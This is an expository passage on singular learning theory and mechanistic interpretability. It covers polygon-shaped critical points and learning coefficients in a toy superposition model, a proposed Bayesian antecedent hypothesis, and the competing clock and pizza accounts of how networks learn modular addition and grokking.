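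In the best pentagon, five features have vectors of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282, and the network always outputs zero for the sixth. If every term is multiplied by three to avoid fractions, each of the five features contributes 0.034 for errors in its own output and 0.013 for leakage between neighbours. The sixth feature contributes 1, because the average square of its value is 1/3. The total is about 1.237, four fifths of which comes from the sixth feature. Dividing by 18 gives a loss of 0.0687.

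In the best hexagon, the vectors have length 1.321 and the biases are −0.618. Each feature contributes 0.145, and the loss is 0.0482. The network reconstructs each feature about three times worse than in the pentagon, but it represents all six. The hexagon has the lowest loss here of the arrangements Chen and colleagues found, although six independent features would not form one.

### Eighteen kinds of polygon

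Training slows down or stops at a critical point, a parameter setting where the loss has zero slope in every direction. Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points of this model if there are at least as many features as corners. They found the length and bias for each polygon by solving a pair of polynomial equations. For larger polygons, they found solutions when the number of corners was a multiple of four, but none for any other number from 9 to 203.

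With six features, they catalogued 18 families of critical points but did not claim the list was complete. The families differ in how the network treats each feature. It can represent a feature with a vector at one corner of the polygon. It can also silence a feature with a bias so negative that the output is always zero. Each silent feature adds 1/18, or about 0.0556, to the loss.

The model can also output a constant for a feature by giving it a zero vector and a small positive bias. The best constant is the feature's average value, 1/12, because the feature is active one time in six and averages one half when active. Using this constant lowers the feature's contribution to the loss from 0.0556 to 0.0486.

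In Chen and colleagues' notation, the number is how many corners the polygon has, each plus sign marks a constant guess, and each minus sign marks a silent corner of a 4-gon. The 5⁺-gon is a pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth feature. In the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon, the network represents three features, guesses a constant for two and keeps one silent. The table shows how five of the labels describe the six features. Its last column gives the learning coefficient λ, which is estimated for the 4-gons and theoretical for the rest.

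| Polygon | Represented | Guessed | Silent | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4⁺⁺⁻ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.1528 | 4.1 (estimated) |
| 4⁺ | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.1042 | 5.8 (estimated) |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.0687 | 7 |
| 5⁺ | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.0482 | 8.5 |

### Counting the learning coefficients

The theoretical values come from counting directions in the model's 18-dimensional parameter space. At the 6-gon, only rotating all the vectors together leaves the loss unchanged. Chen and colleagues checked that the loss rises as the square of the distance in the other 17 directions. Each of these contributes one half to λ, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

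At the 5-gon, the sixth feature's output is zero, so its bias can vary without changing the loss, as can the two coordinates of its vector as long as the vector stays short. Rotation adds a fourth free direction. The other 14 directions each contribute 1/2 to the learning coefficient, giving λ = 7.

The 5⁺-gon has the same five vectors as the 5-gon, with the same lengths and biases, so the two would look alike in a drawing. But the sixth bias must now equal 1/12, since any other guess increases the loss. The sixth vector must be zero, since any nonzero vector would make the guess vary with the input. Those three parameters are no longer free, so 17 directions remain and λ is again 8.5. The 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon therefore have the same learning coefficient, although the 5⁺-gon represents five features and the 6-gon represents six.

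This method fails for the 4-gons. Neighbouring vectors in a square are at right angles, so their overlap and biases are exactly zero, which puts the network at the kink in the ReLU. The curvature of the loss there depends on the direction of movement. In the four-feature model, Chen and colleagues obtained values of λ from 4 to 5.5, depending on the direction. With six features, they had no theoretical values for the 4-gons and relied on estimates.

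### From five corners to six

The 5-gon has the lower learning coefficient and the 6-gon has the lower loss, so the posterior should put more weight on the 5-gon when there are few samples and on the 6-gon when there are many. Chen and colleagues find the number of samples at which this changes by setting the two free energies equal. Each free energy is nL + λ log n plus a constant, where log is the natural logarithm.

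No general method gives the constant, so they approximated it from the prior. Their prior is a bell curve centred on zero for every parameter, which favours small weights. A polygon's constant is then half its squared weight norm, up to a term that is the same for all of them. It is 3.624 for the 5-gon and 6.378 for the 6-gon, which has longer vectors and larger biases. The equation is

0.02055 n = 1.5 ln n + 2.7535.

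The left side is the 6-gon's advantage in loss, and the right side is its disadvantage in complexity and weight norm. The two sides are equal at n = 601, where the left is 12.35 and the right is 9.60 + 2.75. Without the constant 2.75, the solution would be n ≈ 445, so roughly a quarter of the predicted sample size depends on the term that Chen and colleagues understand least. The value for the 5-gon is only a lower bound, because its free bias can lie far from zero and increase the weight norm. A higher value would make the switch happen at a smaller n.

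If we compare only these two polygons, the formula predicts that the 6-gon's share of the posterior weight will rise from about 14 per cent at 500 samples to about 86 per cent at 700.

To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior with a Markov chain, a random walk that in the long run visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight. They generated ten datasets at each value of n and drew 3,000 parameter settings for each dataset. They sorted the settings by the number of corners in the outline of the six vectors and by the number of positive biases. Since a setting with five corners may not be close to the 5-gon, they also grouped similar settings into clusters and inspected examples from each. The most common polygon changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700.

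In the same test with five features, the posterior moved from the 4-gon to the 5-gon. As the formula had also predicted, the 4⁺-gon never became the most common, although its loss is lower than the 4-gon's. With four features, the 4-gon has zero loss and dominated at every sample size.

The free energy formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data, but these results are good evidence that it can be useful at several hundred samples. Below about 400 samples, many of the sampled settings were far from any known polygon, and Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the comparison in that range. The random walk also failed at much larger sample sizes. At n = 4,000, most chains started near the 5⁺-gon and rarely left it, so the share of 6-gons depended mainly on where the chains started.

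The agreement at 600 to 700 samples also depends on how the loss is scaled. Chen and colleagues define their probability model with a factor of one half in front of the squared error, but omit this factor from the loss they put into the formula. If they had included it, the free energies would cross at about 1,300 samples. The close match therefore supports the formula only if they also omitted the factor when sampling.

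### What happened in training

These results concern the posterior. The review *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that SLT does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, in which each step follows the slope of the loss on a small batch of data. Chen and colleagues therefore also trained networks with stochastic gradient descent and recorded where they settled.

The first set of experiments used 1,000 training samples and started each run close to a 4-gon, with a little random noise added to the weights. This starting point was chosen so that runs would pass through high-loss polygons early on, which made transitions easier to observe. The second set also used 1,000 training samples but started 400 runs from parameters drawn from the posterior at n = 100. λ was estimated repeatedly during the runs, with a method that sometimes returned impossible negative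 values at the polygons with the most free directions.

The loss curves in both sets had long plateaus at the values the formula gives for the known polygons. In the paper's main example, the run went from the 4⁺⁺⁻-gon to the 4⁺-gon and then to the 5-gon. Its loss fell from about 0.153 to 0.104 and then to 0.069, and the estimated learning coefficient jumped each time. Many runs had no transition. Only seven of the runs from 30 random seeds had one, and an appendix contains all seven.

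Across the experiments, Chen and colleagues list eight transitions, which form four sequences:

4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻

4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻

4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4

4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺

The loss fell and the estimated λ rose in every transition. Translating the labels into features shows that in each of the first seven transitions, the network starts to represent one feature for which it had been making a constant guess, and the number of silent features stays the same. In the third sequence, for example, the network first represents two features and guesses two, then represents three and guesses one, and finally represents four. Two features are silent throughout.

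The weights suggest that the number of silent features at the start largely determines which polygon a run can reach. A silent feature's output is zero on every input, so a small change to its bias doesn't affect the loss, and training leaves the bias unchanged. The feature therefore tends to stay silent. A guessed feature's output is above zero on every input and nearly always slightly wrong, so each batch of data shifts its parameters a little, and it can eventually acquire a vector of its own. A run that starts with three silent features ends at the 4⁻-gon, with three features represented, even though many polygons have a lower loss.

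The step from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon is the exception, because it turns a silent feature into a guessed one. The feature cannot have been completely silent for the whole plateau, because then its bias would not have changed.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

The polygons that hold most of the posterior are also the ones where training runs pause. Chen and colleagues expect this because the critical points of the loss shape both the posterior and training. They acknowledge that nothing guarantees a stronger result, a link between the transitions themselves, but they propose one as the *Bayesian antecedent hypothesis*: for every dynamical transition in the training of a neural network, there is a Bayesian transition between the same two regions of parameter space.

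The Bayesian transition only requires two regions to change places in the ranking by posterior weight at some number of samples, even if a third region outweighs both. The hypothesis also does not require every Bayesian transition to appear in training. The switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon is the clearest Bayesian transition in the model, but Chen and colleagues never saw it in training. They suggest that such a transition may be too improbable at any given step, or that a barrier of high loss may separate the two regions. The silent sixth feature of the 5-gon is a more specific possible reason. The 5⁺-gon does not provide an easy alternative route either, because the loss rises in every direction from it except rotation.

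If we ignore the constants, the hypothesis reduces to a simple test. Let ΔL be the change in loss and Δλ the change in learning coefficient. The free energies are equal when

n / ln n = −Δλ / ΔL.

The left side is positive for any n above 1. Since ΔL is negative when the loss falls, a solution can exist only if λ rises. Daniel Murfet, one of the paper's authors, explained in an online discussion that this condition is the only real obstacle to a solution when n is large enough. He added that the condition will be hard to prove in larger networks, but that researchers can compare estimates of λ from before and after a transition. A fall in both loss and λ would count against the hypothesis.

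All eight transitions pass this test. For six of them, Chen and colleagues also found a Bayesian transition when they included the constants. For the step from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon, they calculated a critical sample size of about 380, or about 327 without the constants. The figure of 380 uses an estimated difference of 2 between the learning coefficients. Using the theoretical value of 7 for the 5-gon and the estimate for the 4⁺-gon reduces the difference to 1.24 and the critical sample size to about 240.

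They judged the other two cases inconclusive: the steps from the 4⁺⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 4⁺⁻⁻-gon and from the 4⁺⁻⁻⁻-gon to the 4⁻⁻-gon. The estimated λ rises by only 0.2 in the first and less than 0.1 in the second, well within the uncertainty of the estimates. The formula puts both switches below 30 samples, where there is little reason to trust it.

The hypothesis also implies that if transitions occur in the same order in training as they do with growing sample size, each transition in a run with several should bring a smaller drop in loss per unit of λ than the one before. The longest sequence fits this pattern, with successive drops of about 0.029, 0.018 and 0.005 per unit of λ, and corresponding critical sample sizes of roughly 190, 380 and 1,600.

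Ranking the 18 families of polygons by falling loss gives almost the same order as ranking them by rising estimated λ. Only two of the 153 possible pairs are out of order, and one of those is the 5⁺-gon and the 6-gon, whose theoretical coefficients are equal. A run that jumped from any known polygon to any other with a lower loss would therefore nearly always have passed the main test. The relation between loss and complexity is a real property of the model, but the training runs add little evidence that they follow the Bayesian order for any reason beyond that relation. A model in which many pairs were out of order would be a much stronger test of the hypothesis.

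The order of stages also has explanations that do not come from SLT. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU or similar function between them. In those networks, training tends to pass near a series of critical points with falling loss, and the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first. Researchers had described this as a progression from simple to complex solutions, but they usually chose a measure of complexity to suit the case, such as the rank of a matrix, while the learning coefficient can be defined the same way for any network. However, the explanation for linear networks relies on some patterns being stronger than others, and here all six features are equally common and important.

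### Where the geometry comes in

The SLT calculation uses the feature geometry twice. Chen and colleagues divided parameter space into regions by counting corners and positive biases, so they already needed to know what the solutions looked like. The count that gives the learning coefficients also depends on this knowledge, because recognizing that three parameters are free requires knowing that the network ignores the sixth feature.

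The hexagon is always the best arrangement with unlimited data, and geometry alone does not show that a Bayesian learner should prefer the pentagon when it has only 500 samples. The free energy formula explains this preference and predicts the sample size at which it ends, and the posterior samples broadly agree with both.

SLT offers a more general reason for the order of the stages. A learner with little evidence should favour solutions with a low learning coefficient and move to more exact ones as the evidence grows. If training follows a similar path, simple polygons should come before complex ones. This explanation is incomplete, because the amount of data stays fixed during a run. It also allows many transitions that did not occur. For example, going from the 4⁺-gon to the 4⁺⁺-gon would lower the loss and raise the estimated λ, but the runs went to the 5-gon instead. The difference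 between guessed and silent features accounts for this, since the step to the 4⁺⁺-gon would need a silent feature to become active. A description of the features explains which step comes next better than the learning coefficient does, although the learning coefficient is better at explaining the overall direction.

The learning coefficient is also a poor guide to what has changed. *Math for AI safety* describes jumps in its estimated value as moments when a new piece of internal structure forms. That fits the first seven transitions, where the network begins to represent another feature each time. But the step from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon raises the theoretical λ by 1.5 when the network only replaces an output of zero with a constant guess. Adding a sixth corner to the 5-gon would also raise it by 1.5, so the coefficient alone cannot distinguish a new feature from a better guess. The loss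 would help here, since it falls by 0.007 for the guess and by 0.021 for the new corner, but interpreting those numbers requires knowing the polygons.

SLT researchers divide the findings about this model into mechanistic and thermodynamic claims. The mechanistic claims, which are specific to this model, are that its critical points are polygons, that training forms increasingly complex polygons, that a 4-gon can turn into a 5-gon, and that polygons with a higher loss mostly have a lower λ. The thermodynamic claims are meant to hold for learning systems in general. They include the claims that the posterior concentrates near critical points, that both training and Bayesian learning proceed through transitions, and that both kinds of transition lower the free energy. Researchers don't expect to find polygons in a large language model, so the toy model is useful to SLT mostly for the thermodynamic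 claims.

The training sets had 1,000 samples, and at that size the formula gives the 5⁺-gon a free energy about 3.4 higher than the 5-gon's. Posterior samples at n = 1,000 also contained fewer 5⁺-gons than 5-gons. A run that moves from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon therefore lowers its loss but raises its free energy. The free-energy ranking would reverse only at about 1,600 samples. This is compatible with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which requires only that the ranking change at some sample size, but it means that a training run can move towards a region with lower posterior probability given the same data.

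## The circuit found in networks that learn modular addition

In modular addition, unlike in the superposition model, researchers must find out which features the network represents. Nanda and colleagues did this for a one-layer transformer with p = 113 and found that the network turns addition into rotation around a circle. They called the algorithm Fourier multiplication, after the branch of mathematics that splits patterns into waves. Most later papers call it the clock algorithm.

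### Addition as rotation

The network receives a, b and an equals sign. It looks up a list of 128 numbers, called an embedding, for each symbol. An attention layer then brings information about a and b together at the equals sign, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes it. An output matrix converts the neurons' activations into a score, or logit, for each of the 113 possible answers. The network predicts the answer with the highest logit.

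The embeddings start out random, but after training they consist mostly of sine and cosine waves. Choose a whole number k, the frequency, and let w = 2πk/p. The embedding of a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Increasing a by 1 rotates the point by the angle w, and after p steps the point returns to its starting position. Its position therefore depends only on the remainder when a is divided by p, as the task requires.

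To add two numbers, the network combines their angles using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then compares the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the output matrix can store them as weights. The expression reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

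For example, when p = 7 and k = 1, the sum 3 + 6 leaves a remainder of 2. Each step is 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees, with coordinates (−0.90, 0.43), and 6 is at 308.6 degrees, with coordinates (0.62, −0.78). By the identities, the combined angle has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2. The logit is 1 for the answer 2, 0.62 for 1 and 3, −0.22 for 0 and 4, and −0.90 for 5 and 6.

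With p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the wrong answer one step away on the circle. The right answer has a logit of 1, and the wrong one has a logit of cos(2π/113), or 0.998. Changing the frequency only changes which wrong answer this is. At frequency 14, it is the answer that is off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn. But at frequency 35, an answer that is off by 8 has a logit of −0.99, so adding the two waves puts its logit far below the right answer's.

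The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weights, the five waves reinforce one another at the right answer (constructive interference), where they add up to 5, and partly cancel elsewhere. They add up to about 2.6 at the highest-scoring wrong answer, which is off by 16. One frequency would be enough if the network multiplied its logits by a very large factor, but that would take large weights, which weight decay discourages.

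The identities require multiplying a function of a by a function of b. An ordinary layer of weights cannot do this directly, but an attention head can, because it multiplies the information it copies by a factor that depends on the inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that in all four heads this factor was close to one half plus the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. Two heads used it to form products of waves at a single frequency, while the other two mainly amplified the embeddings.

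### Evidence from weights and ablations

A Fourier transform can split any list of 113 numbers into a constant and waves of 56 frequencies. Only six frequencies were substantial in the embedding matrix, and the network used five of them in its later layers. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, reproduced the matrix from the neurons to the logits with an error below 0.55 per cent of its overall size. Projecting the neurons' activations onto these directions gave functions close to cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), as the algorithm requires, with 93 to 98 per cent of the variance explained.

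The ablations show that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test on four networks trained from other random starting weights. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed between networks. Removing the key frequencies raised the loss from about 0.0000002 to between 6.5 and 11, worse than the 4.7 expected from guessing at random among 113 answers. By the standards of faithfulness and completeness described earlier, the key frequencies are close to a perfect circuit.

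The evidence on how individual neurons produce these waves is less complete. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with products of waves at one frequency explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in their activations. Replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent, but the other 79 neurons were left unchanged. The formulas also describe activations after the ReLU, so they do not show whether attention or the ReLU did the multiplying, which is the subject of much of the later dispute about the circuit.

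Networks with other designs also rely on a few frequencies. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found a few dominant frequencies in the embeddings of a transformer and of two simpler networks without attention, all trained with p = 97. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also found that networks relied on a small set of frequencies, using p = 31. It ranked the frequencies by their strength in the first layer and then kept or removed the strongest ones, with randomly chosen frequencies as a control.

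### Memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues turned the ablations into two progress measures. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only a constant and the key-frequency part of the logits are kept. It falls as soon as that part can solve the task by itself, even if the rest of the network still interferes. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data when the key frequencies are removed. A memorised table should be spread over many frequencies, so removing the key ones should affect it little. A rise in excluded loss therefore suggests that the network has come to rely on the rule.

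The measures divide the main run into three stages. The first, memorisation, lasted 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data). Training loss and excluded loss fell together while test loss and restricted loss stayed high, so the network was fitting the data without the frequencies it would later use.

Circuit formation lasted from epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400. Training loss and test loss hardly changed during this phase, but excluded loss rose, restricted loss began to fall and the weight norm shrank. The network was moving gradually from the memorised table to the clock algorithm while still fitting the same training examples almost perfectly.

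Cleanup took place between epochs 9,400 and 14,000. Test loss dropped suddenly, the weight norm fell sharply and the embeddings became concentrated on fewer frequencies. The sudden generalisation in grokking therefore came after the network had largely built the circuit. Nanda and colleagues attribute cleanup to weight decay, which removes the memorised table once the circuit can fit the training data with smaller weights. Until the table is gone, what remains of it distorts the network's answers to test examples.

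Varying the weight decay supports this explanation. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to generalise, and without any regularisation they did not grok. All five networks had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of the later stages varied.

Barez and colleagues describe grokking as the setting in which researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. Nanda and colleagues suggest computing excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the highest value, which avoids needing a finished network to identify the final frequencies. This version still assumes that waves are the right thing to look for.

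The assumption can fail on modular multiplication, a closely related task where the useful waves run over exponents. For example, modulo 7, the numbers 3, 2 and 6 are the first, second and third powers of 3, so 3 × 2 = 6 becomes 1 + 2 = 3 when written in exponents. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses this approach to analyse a transformer trained on multiplication. Earlier researchers had looked at ordinary frequencies and found no clear sparse pattern.

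Later studies suggest that the circuit begins to form earlier than previously thought. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks without attention and measured the phase of each neuron's wave, meaning how far it is shifted along the number line. In the clock algorithm, the shift in a neuron's output weights should equal the sum of the shifts in its two sets of input weights. This relation already largely held in networks trained on data with so many wrong labels that they reached only 0.40 per cent accuracy. An idealised network built from the measured phases reached 95.8 per cent. The same procedure also gave substantial accuracy when the real network had fitted its training data but not yet generalised.

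The study concludes that training sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The evidence is closer to a probe than to an intervention. The idealised network is built with clean waves, so its success shows that the phases contain the right information, but not that the original network was using it.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, also describe three stages, but with different boundaries. They trained a two-layer network without attention on 75 per cent of the table for p = 23. In their memorisation stage, many frequencies grow within each neuron at different speeds, so the network fits the data with a noisy version of the waves. In the next stage, one frequency becomes dominant in each neuron, weight decay prunes the others, and test loss falls sharply while the weight norm is still growing. After about 10,000 steps, weight decay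 is the main influence and slowly brings test accuracy close to perfect.

In the run that Nanda and colleagues analysed, by contrast, the weight norm began shrinking well before test loss fell. A falling norm is therefore not a reliable sign that a network is forming the circuit, although both groups say that weight decay removes what the final solution does not need.

He and colleagues also show how test accuracy can mislead. Their network adds its two inputs, so it must give the same answer to 5 + 9 as to 9 + 5. By the end of memorisation, it was right on every test example whose reversed pair was in the training data and failed completely on the others. With 75 per cent of the table in the training set, about three quarters of the test examples have their reversed pair there.

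### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) questioned whether networks like these always learn the clock algorithm. They trained one-layer transformers with p = 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, in which a and b always receive equal weight. Constant attention adds the two embeddings but cannot multiply them, yet these networks also solved the task perfectly and placed the numbers on circles.

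Zhong and colleagues worked out an algorithm that needs no multiplication. The network first takes the midpoint between the points for a and b, which lies inside the circle. Its coordinates are

cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum modulo p have midpoints on a single line through the centre. The network only has to identify which line contains the midpoint. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

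In the example with p = 7, the pairs 3 + 6 and 1 + 1 both give 2. The midpoint for 1 + 1 is on the circle, at 51.4 degrees. The midpoint for 3 + 6 is on the same line through the centre, but on the opposite side and 0.22 from the centre. The network has to treat the two sides alike, which it can do by taking absolute values. Two ReLU neurons compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then doubles the angle, which gives w(a + b), as in the clock algorithm.

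The resulting logits are

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

clock: cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is a weakness because when a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and all the logits are close to zero. Networks use several circles, which compensates for this because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a constant-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent. With three circles, it was 91.4 per cent.

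Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in that of b. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the responses should be identical and the measure should be close to 1. In the clock algorithm, the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other, so the responses generally differ. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation among all pairs. It is low for the pizza algorithm, where this logit depends strongly on a − b.

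A typical network with constant attention scored 0.99 on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while a typical one with ordinary attention scored 0.33 and 0.85. Zhong and colleagues also isolated single circles in the constant-attention network and found that the pizza formula explained over 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, compared with about 75 per cent for the clock formula. This is strong evidence against the clock algorithm in that network.

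Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention continuously between the two designs. Networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. They suggest that widening a network benefits its ordinary layers more than its attention. Some networks had intermediate scores, and may run the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

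The names Clock and Pizza cover only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. Of the one-layer transformers, 34 per cent had embeddings that passed the test for circles, and the share was between 6 and 12 per cent for those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left them largely unexplained. Nanda and colleagues had found similar circuits in every network they checked, so it is unclear how far Nanda and colleagues' result holds when the training set-up changes slightly.

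### One algorithm or several

Two papers from 2025 argue that the differences are smaller than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all these networks follow one general scheme, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets one identify a number within a given range from several remainders, each of which only narrows the possibilities. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

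A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors that could be used to narrow down the answer exactly. But a neuron tuned to one frequency narrows it down approximately, because the neuron is active only for answers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Combining several frequencies leaves only one answer that fits them all. This is constructive interference described in terms of neurons.

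McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies sufficient to give the right answer a clear lead grows only logarithmically with the modulus p. For p = 113, their formula implies that four randomly chosen frequencies have at least an even chance of producing a lead of more than a tenth of the maximum logit. Nanda and colleagues found between three and five frequencies in trained networks. In experiments with larger moduli, the number of frequencies also closely followed a logarithmic curve.

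McCracken and colleagues compare their scheme to an abstract algorithm that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, the clock and the pizza would be two implementations of one scheme, so the theory does not contradict Zhong and colleagues about the details. McCracken and colleagues do correct one detail of the original account. They looked at first-layer neurons before the ReLU and found that most computed a wave in a plus a wave in b, without products. Applying the ReLU to such a sum can produce the products that Nanda and colleagues found in the activations.

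Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, arguing that ordinary training does not produce the clock algorithm at all. They prove that if the first-layer neurons compute such sums with equal shifts for a and b, the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency form a filled disc, as the pizza algorithm's midpoints do. If the shifts for a and b are independent, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. The clock algorithm's circle cannot occur in either case.

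They then examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza. In both, two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation in these inputs, which formed a disc. The neurons in the clock network were also most active when a was close to b, which Zhong and colleagues had considered typical of the pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. Only a design that kept the embeddings of a and b separate, side by side, produced the torus.

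This is good evidence that the first layer of a supposed clock network is more like that of a pizza network than its name suggests, but weaker evidence that the whole computation is the same. On gradient symmetricity, the distributions for ordinary and constant attention were still far apart, with a distance of 0.78, where zero means identical distributions. The distance between ordinary attention and the side-by-side design was 1.24. On distance irrelevance, ordinary and constant attention were only 0.21 apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons in networks with ordinary attention contain a product term before the ReLU, and describe attention there as a weak form of multiplication. They also trained on 90 per cent of the table, so their networks probably showed little of the delay seen in grokking.

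Other researchers have not settled on one description. The abstract of *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* concludes more cautiously that the networks' common feature may be the shape of their representations, which depends on both the data and the architecture. In 2026, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still described the network of Nanda and colleagues as a clock, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* presented the clock and the pizza as two algorithms while citing the attempt to unify them.

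The researchers agree that the networks represent numbers as waves at several frequencies and that the waves reinforce one another at the right answer. They disagree about how much of the multiplication attention performs, and about whether networks that differ in this way are using different algorithms. The second question depends partly on how much detail one expects an algorithm to specify. The ablation results of Nanda and colleagues do not depend on who is right, since both formulas produce waves in a + b at the key frequencies, and neither do the progress measures, which are computed from the logits.

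### Why these frequencies, this algorithm and this delay

He and colleagues partly explain which frequencies a network uses. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. For each neuron and frequency, they tracked the size of the wave and the mismatch between its input and output shifts. In their network, which adds the two inputs, the shifts match when the output shift is twice the input shift. A wave grows faster when it is larger and its mismatch is smaller, and the mismatch shrinks as the wave grows. Small initial advantages therefore compound until one frequency dominates the neuron. He and colleagues proved this for neurons that square their input, in a network that starts from small weights and trains on the whole table.

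This could explain why the frequencies differ between networks with different random seeds. It may also explain why the two networks without attention in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* shared two of their main frequencies. The study presents the overlap as a sign of a common solution, but both networks used the same random seed.

He and colleagues also explain how the neurons combine. Each neuron produces a wave that peaks at the right answer, along with other waves that depend on the neuron's shift. When the neurons of each frequency have evenly spread shifts, most of these other waves cancel. If every frequency is present, this leaves a peak at a + b and two peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. When they replaced the ReLU in a trained network with the absolute value or the square, accuracy remained 100 per cent. With the plain input or its cube, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent,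 which is chance level for p = 23. The network therefore uses the part of the ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as in the pizza algorithm.

None of this explains why the transformers use so few frequencies. The network of He and colleagues used all 11 that exist for p = 23, while Nanda and colleagues' main network used five of 56. McCracken and colleagues found that networks without attention use all the frequencies if they have one layer and a fixed input unit for each number, but only a handful if they learn an embedding first or have more layers. They do not know why, and their theorem shows only that a handful is enough.

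It is also unclear why training produces the waves. They can solve the task, but this does not mean that training must find them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) describes this question as not fully answered and points out that He and colleagues split the weights into frequencies from the start, which assumes that frequencies matter for modular addition.

The delay is the least explained of the three. The progress measures show what happens in the network while test accuracy is flat, but not why circuit formation took 8,000 epochs when memorisation took 1,400. An explanation must also include the relative efficiency of the two solutions, as theories of circuit efficiency do, or the speed at which training changes the features, as theories of lazy training do.

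A learning coefficient might show whether the clock and the pizza are really different solutions, but no published measurement seems to compare them. The hackathon project *investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* estimated the coefficient for trained one-layer networks, and Cullen and colleagues derived it for networks that square their inputs. Neither study sorted its solutions into clocks and pizzas.

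The learning coefficient depends on the architecture as well as on the solution, so comparing networks with ordinary and constant attention would not isolate the effect of the circuit. Networks near the boundary that Zhong and colleagues mapped would be better to compare, because small changes in attention strength or starting weights can determine which algorithm they learn. If such networks had the same size and equal loss but clearly different coefficients, that would be evidence of a real difference between the two circuits. Equal coefficients would be harder to interpret, because different circuits can have the same coefficient, as the pentagon with a constant guess and the hexagon do in the superposition model.

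## The learning coefficient during grokking

During grokking, the estimated λ usually rises as the network memorises its training data and falls as the network generalises. For example, the developers of DevInterp, a software package for estimating learning coefficients, tracked a small network during grokking and found that λ, estimated from the training data alone, closely followed the test loss.

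SLT gives some reason to expect this. If a Bayesian learner's posterior is concentrated around parameters that match the true rule, its expected excess error on new data is about λ/n. The developers still found the match surprising, because ordinary training is not Bayesian, training for more steps does not add samples, and the Bayesian error is not quite the same as test loss. Also, a memorising network does not match the true rule, so most of its error on new data is a large fixed loss, to which λ/n adds only a correction. The λ/n result therefore does not explain why λ should be high when a network has only memorised.

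The developers based their example on the 2023 hackathon project, which had already reported that λ followed test loss. The project's curves were less clear. One reader noted that test loss rose over the first five checkpoints and then fell sharply, but could not find the same turning point in λ. If anything, λ began to climb more steeply there, which the reader thought the falling training loss could explain. These networks generalised early in training, so fitting the data and generalising probably overlapped, and the rise in λ from fitting could have hidden a fall from generalising.

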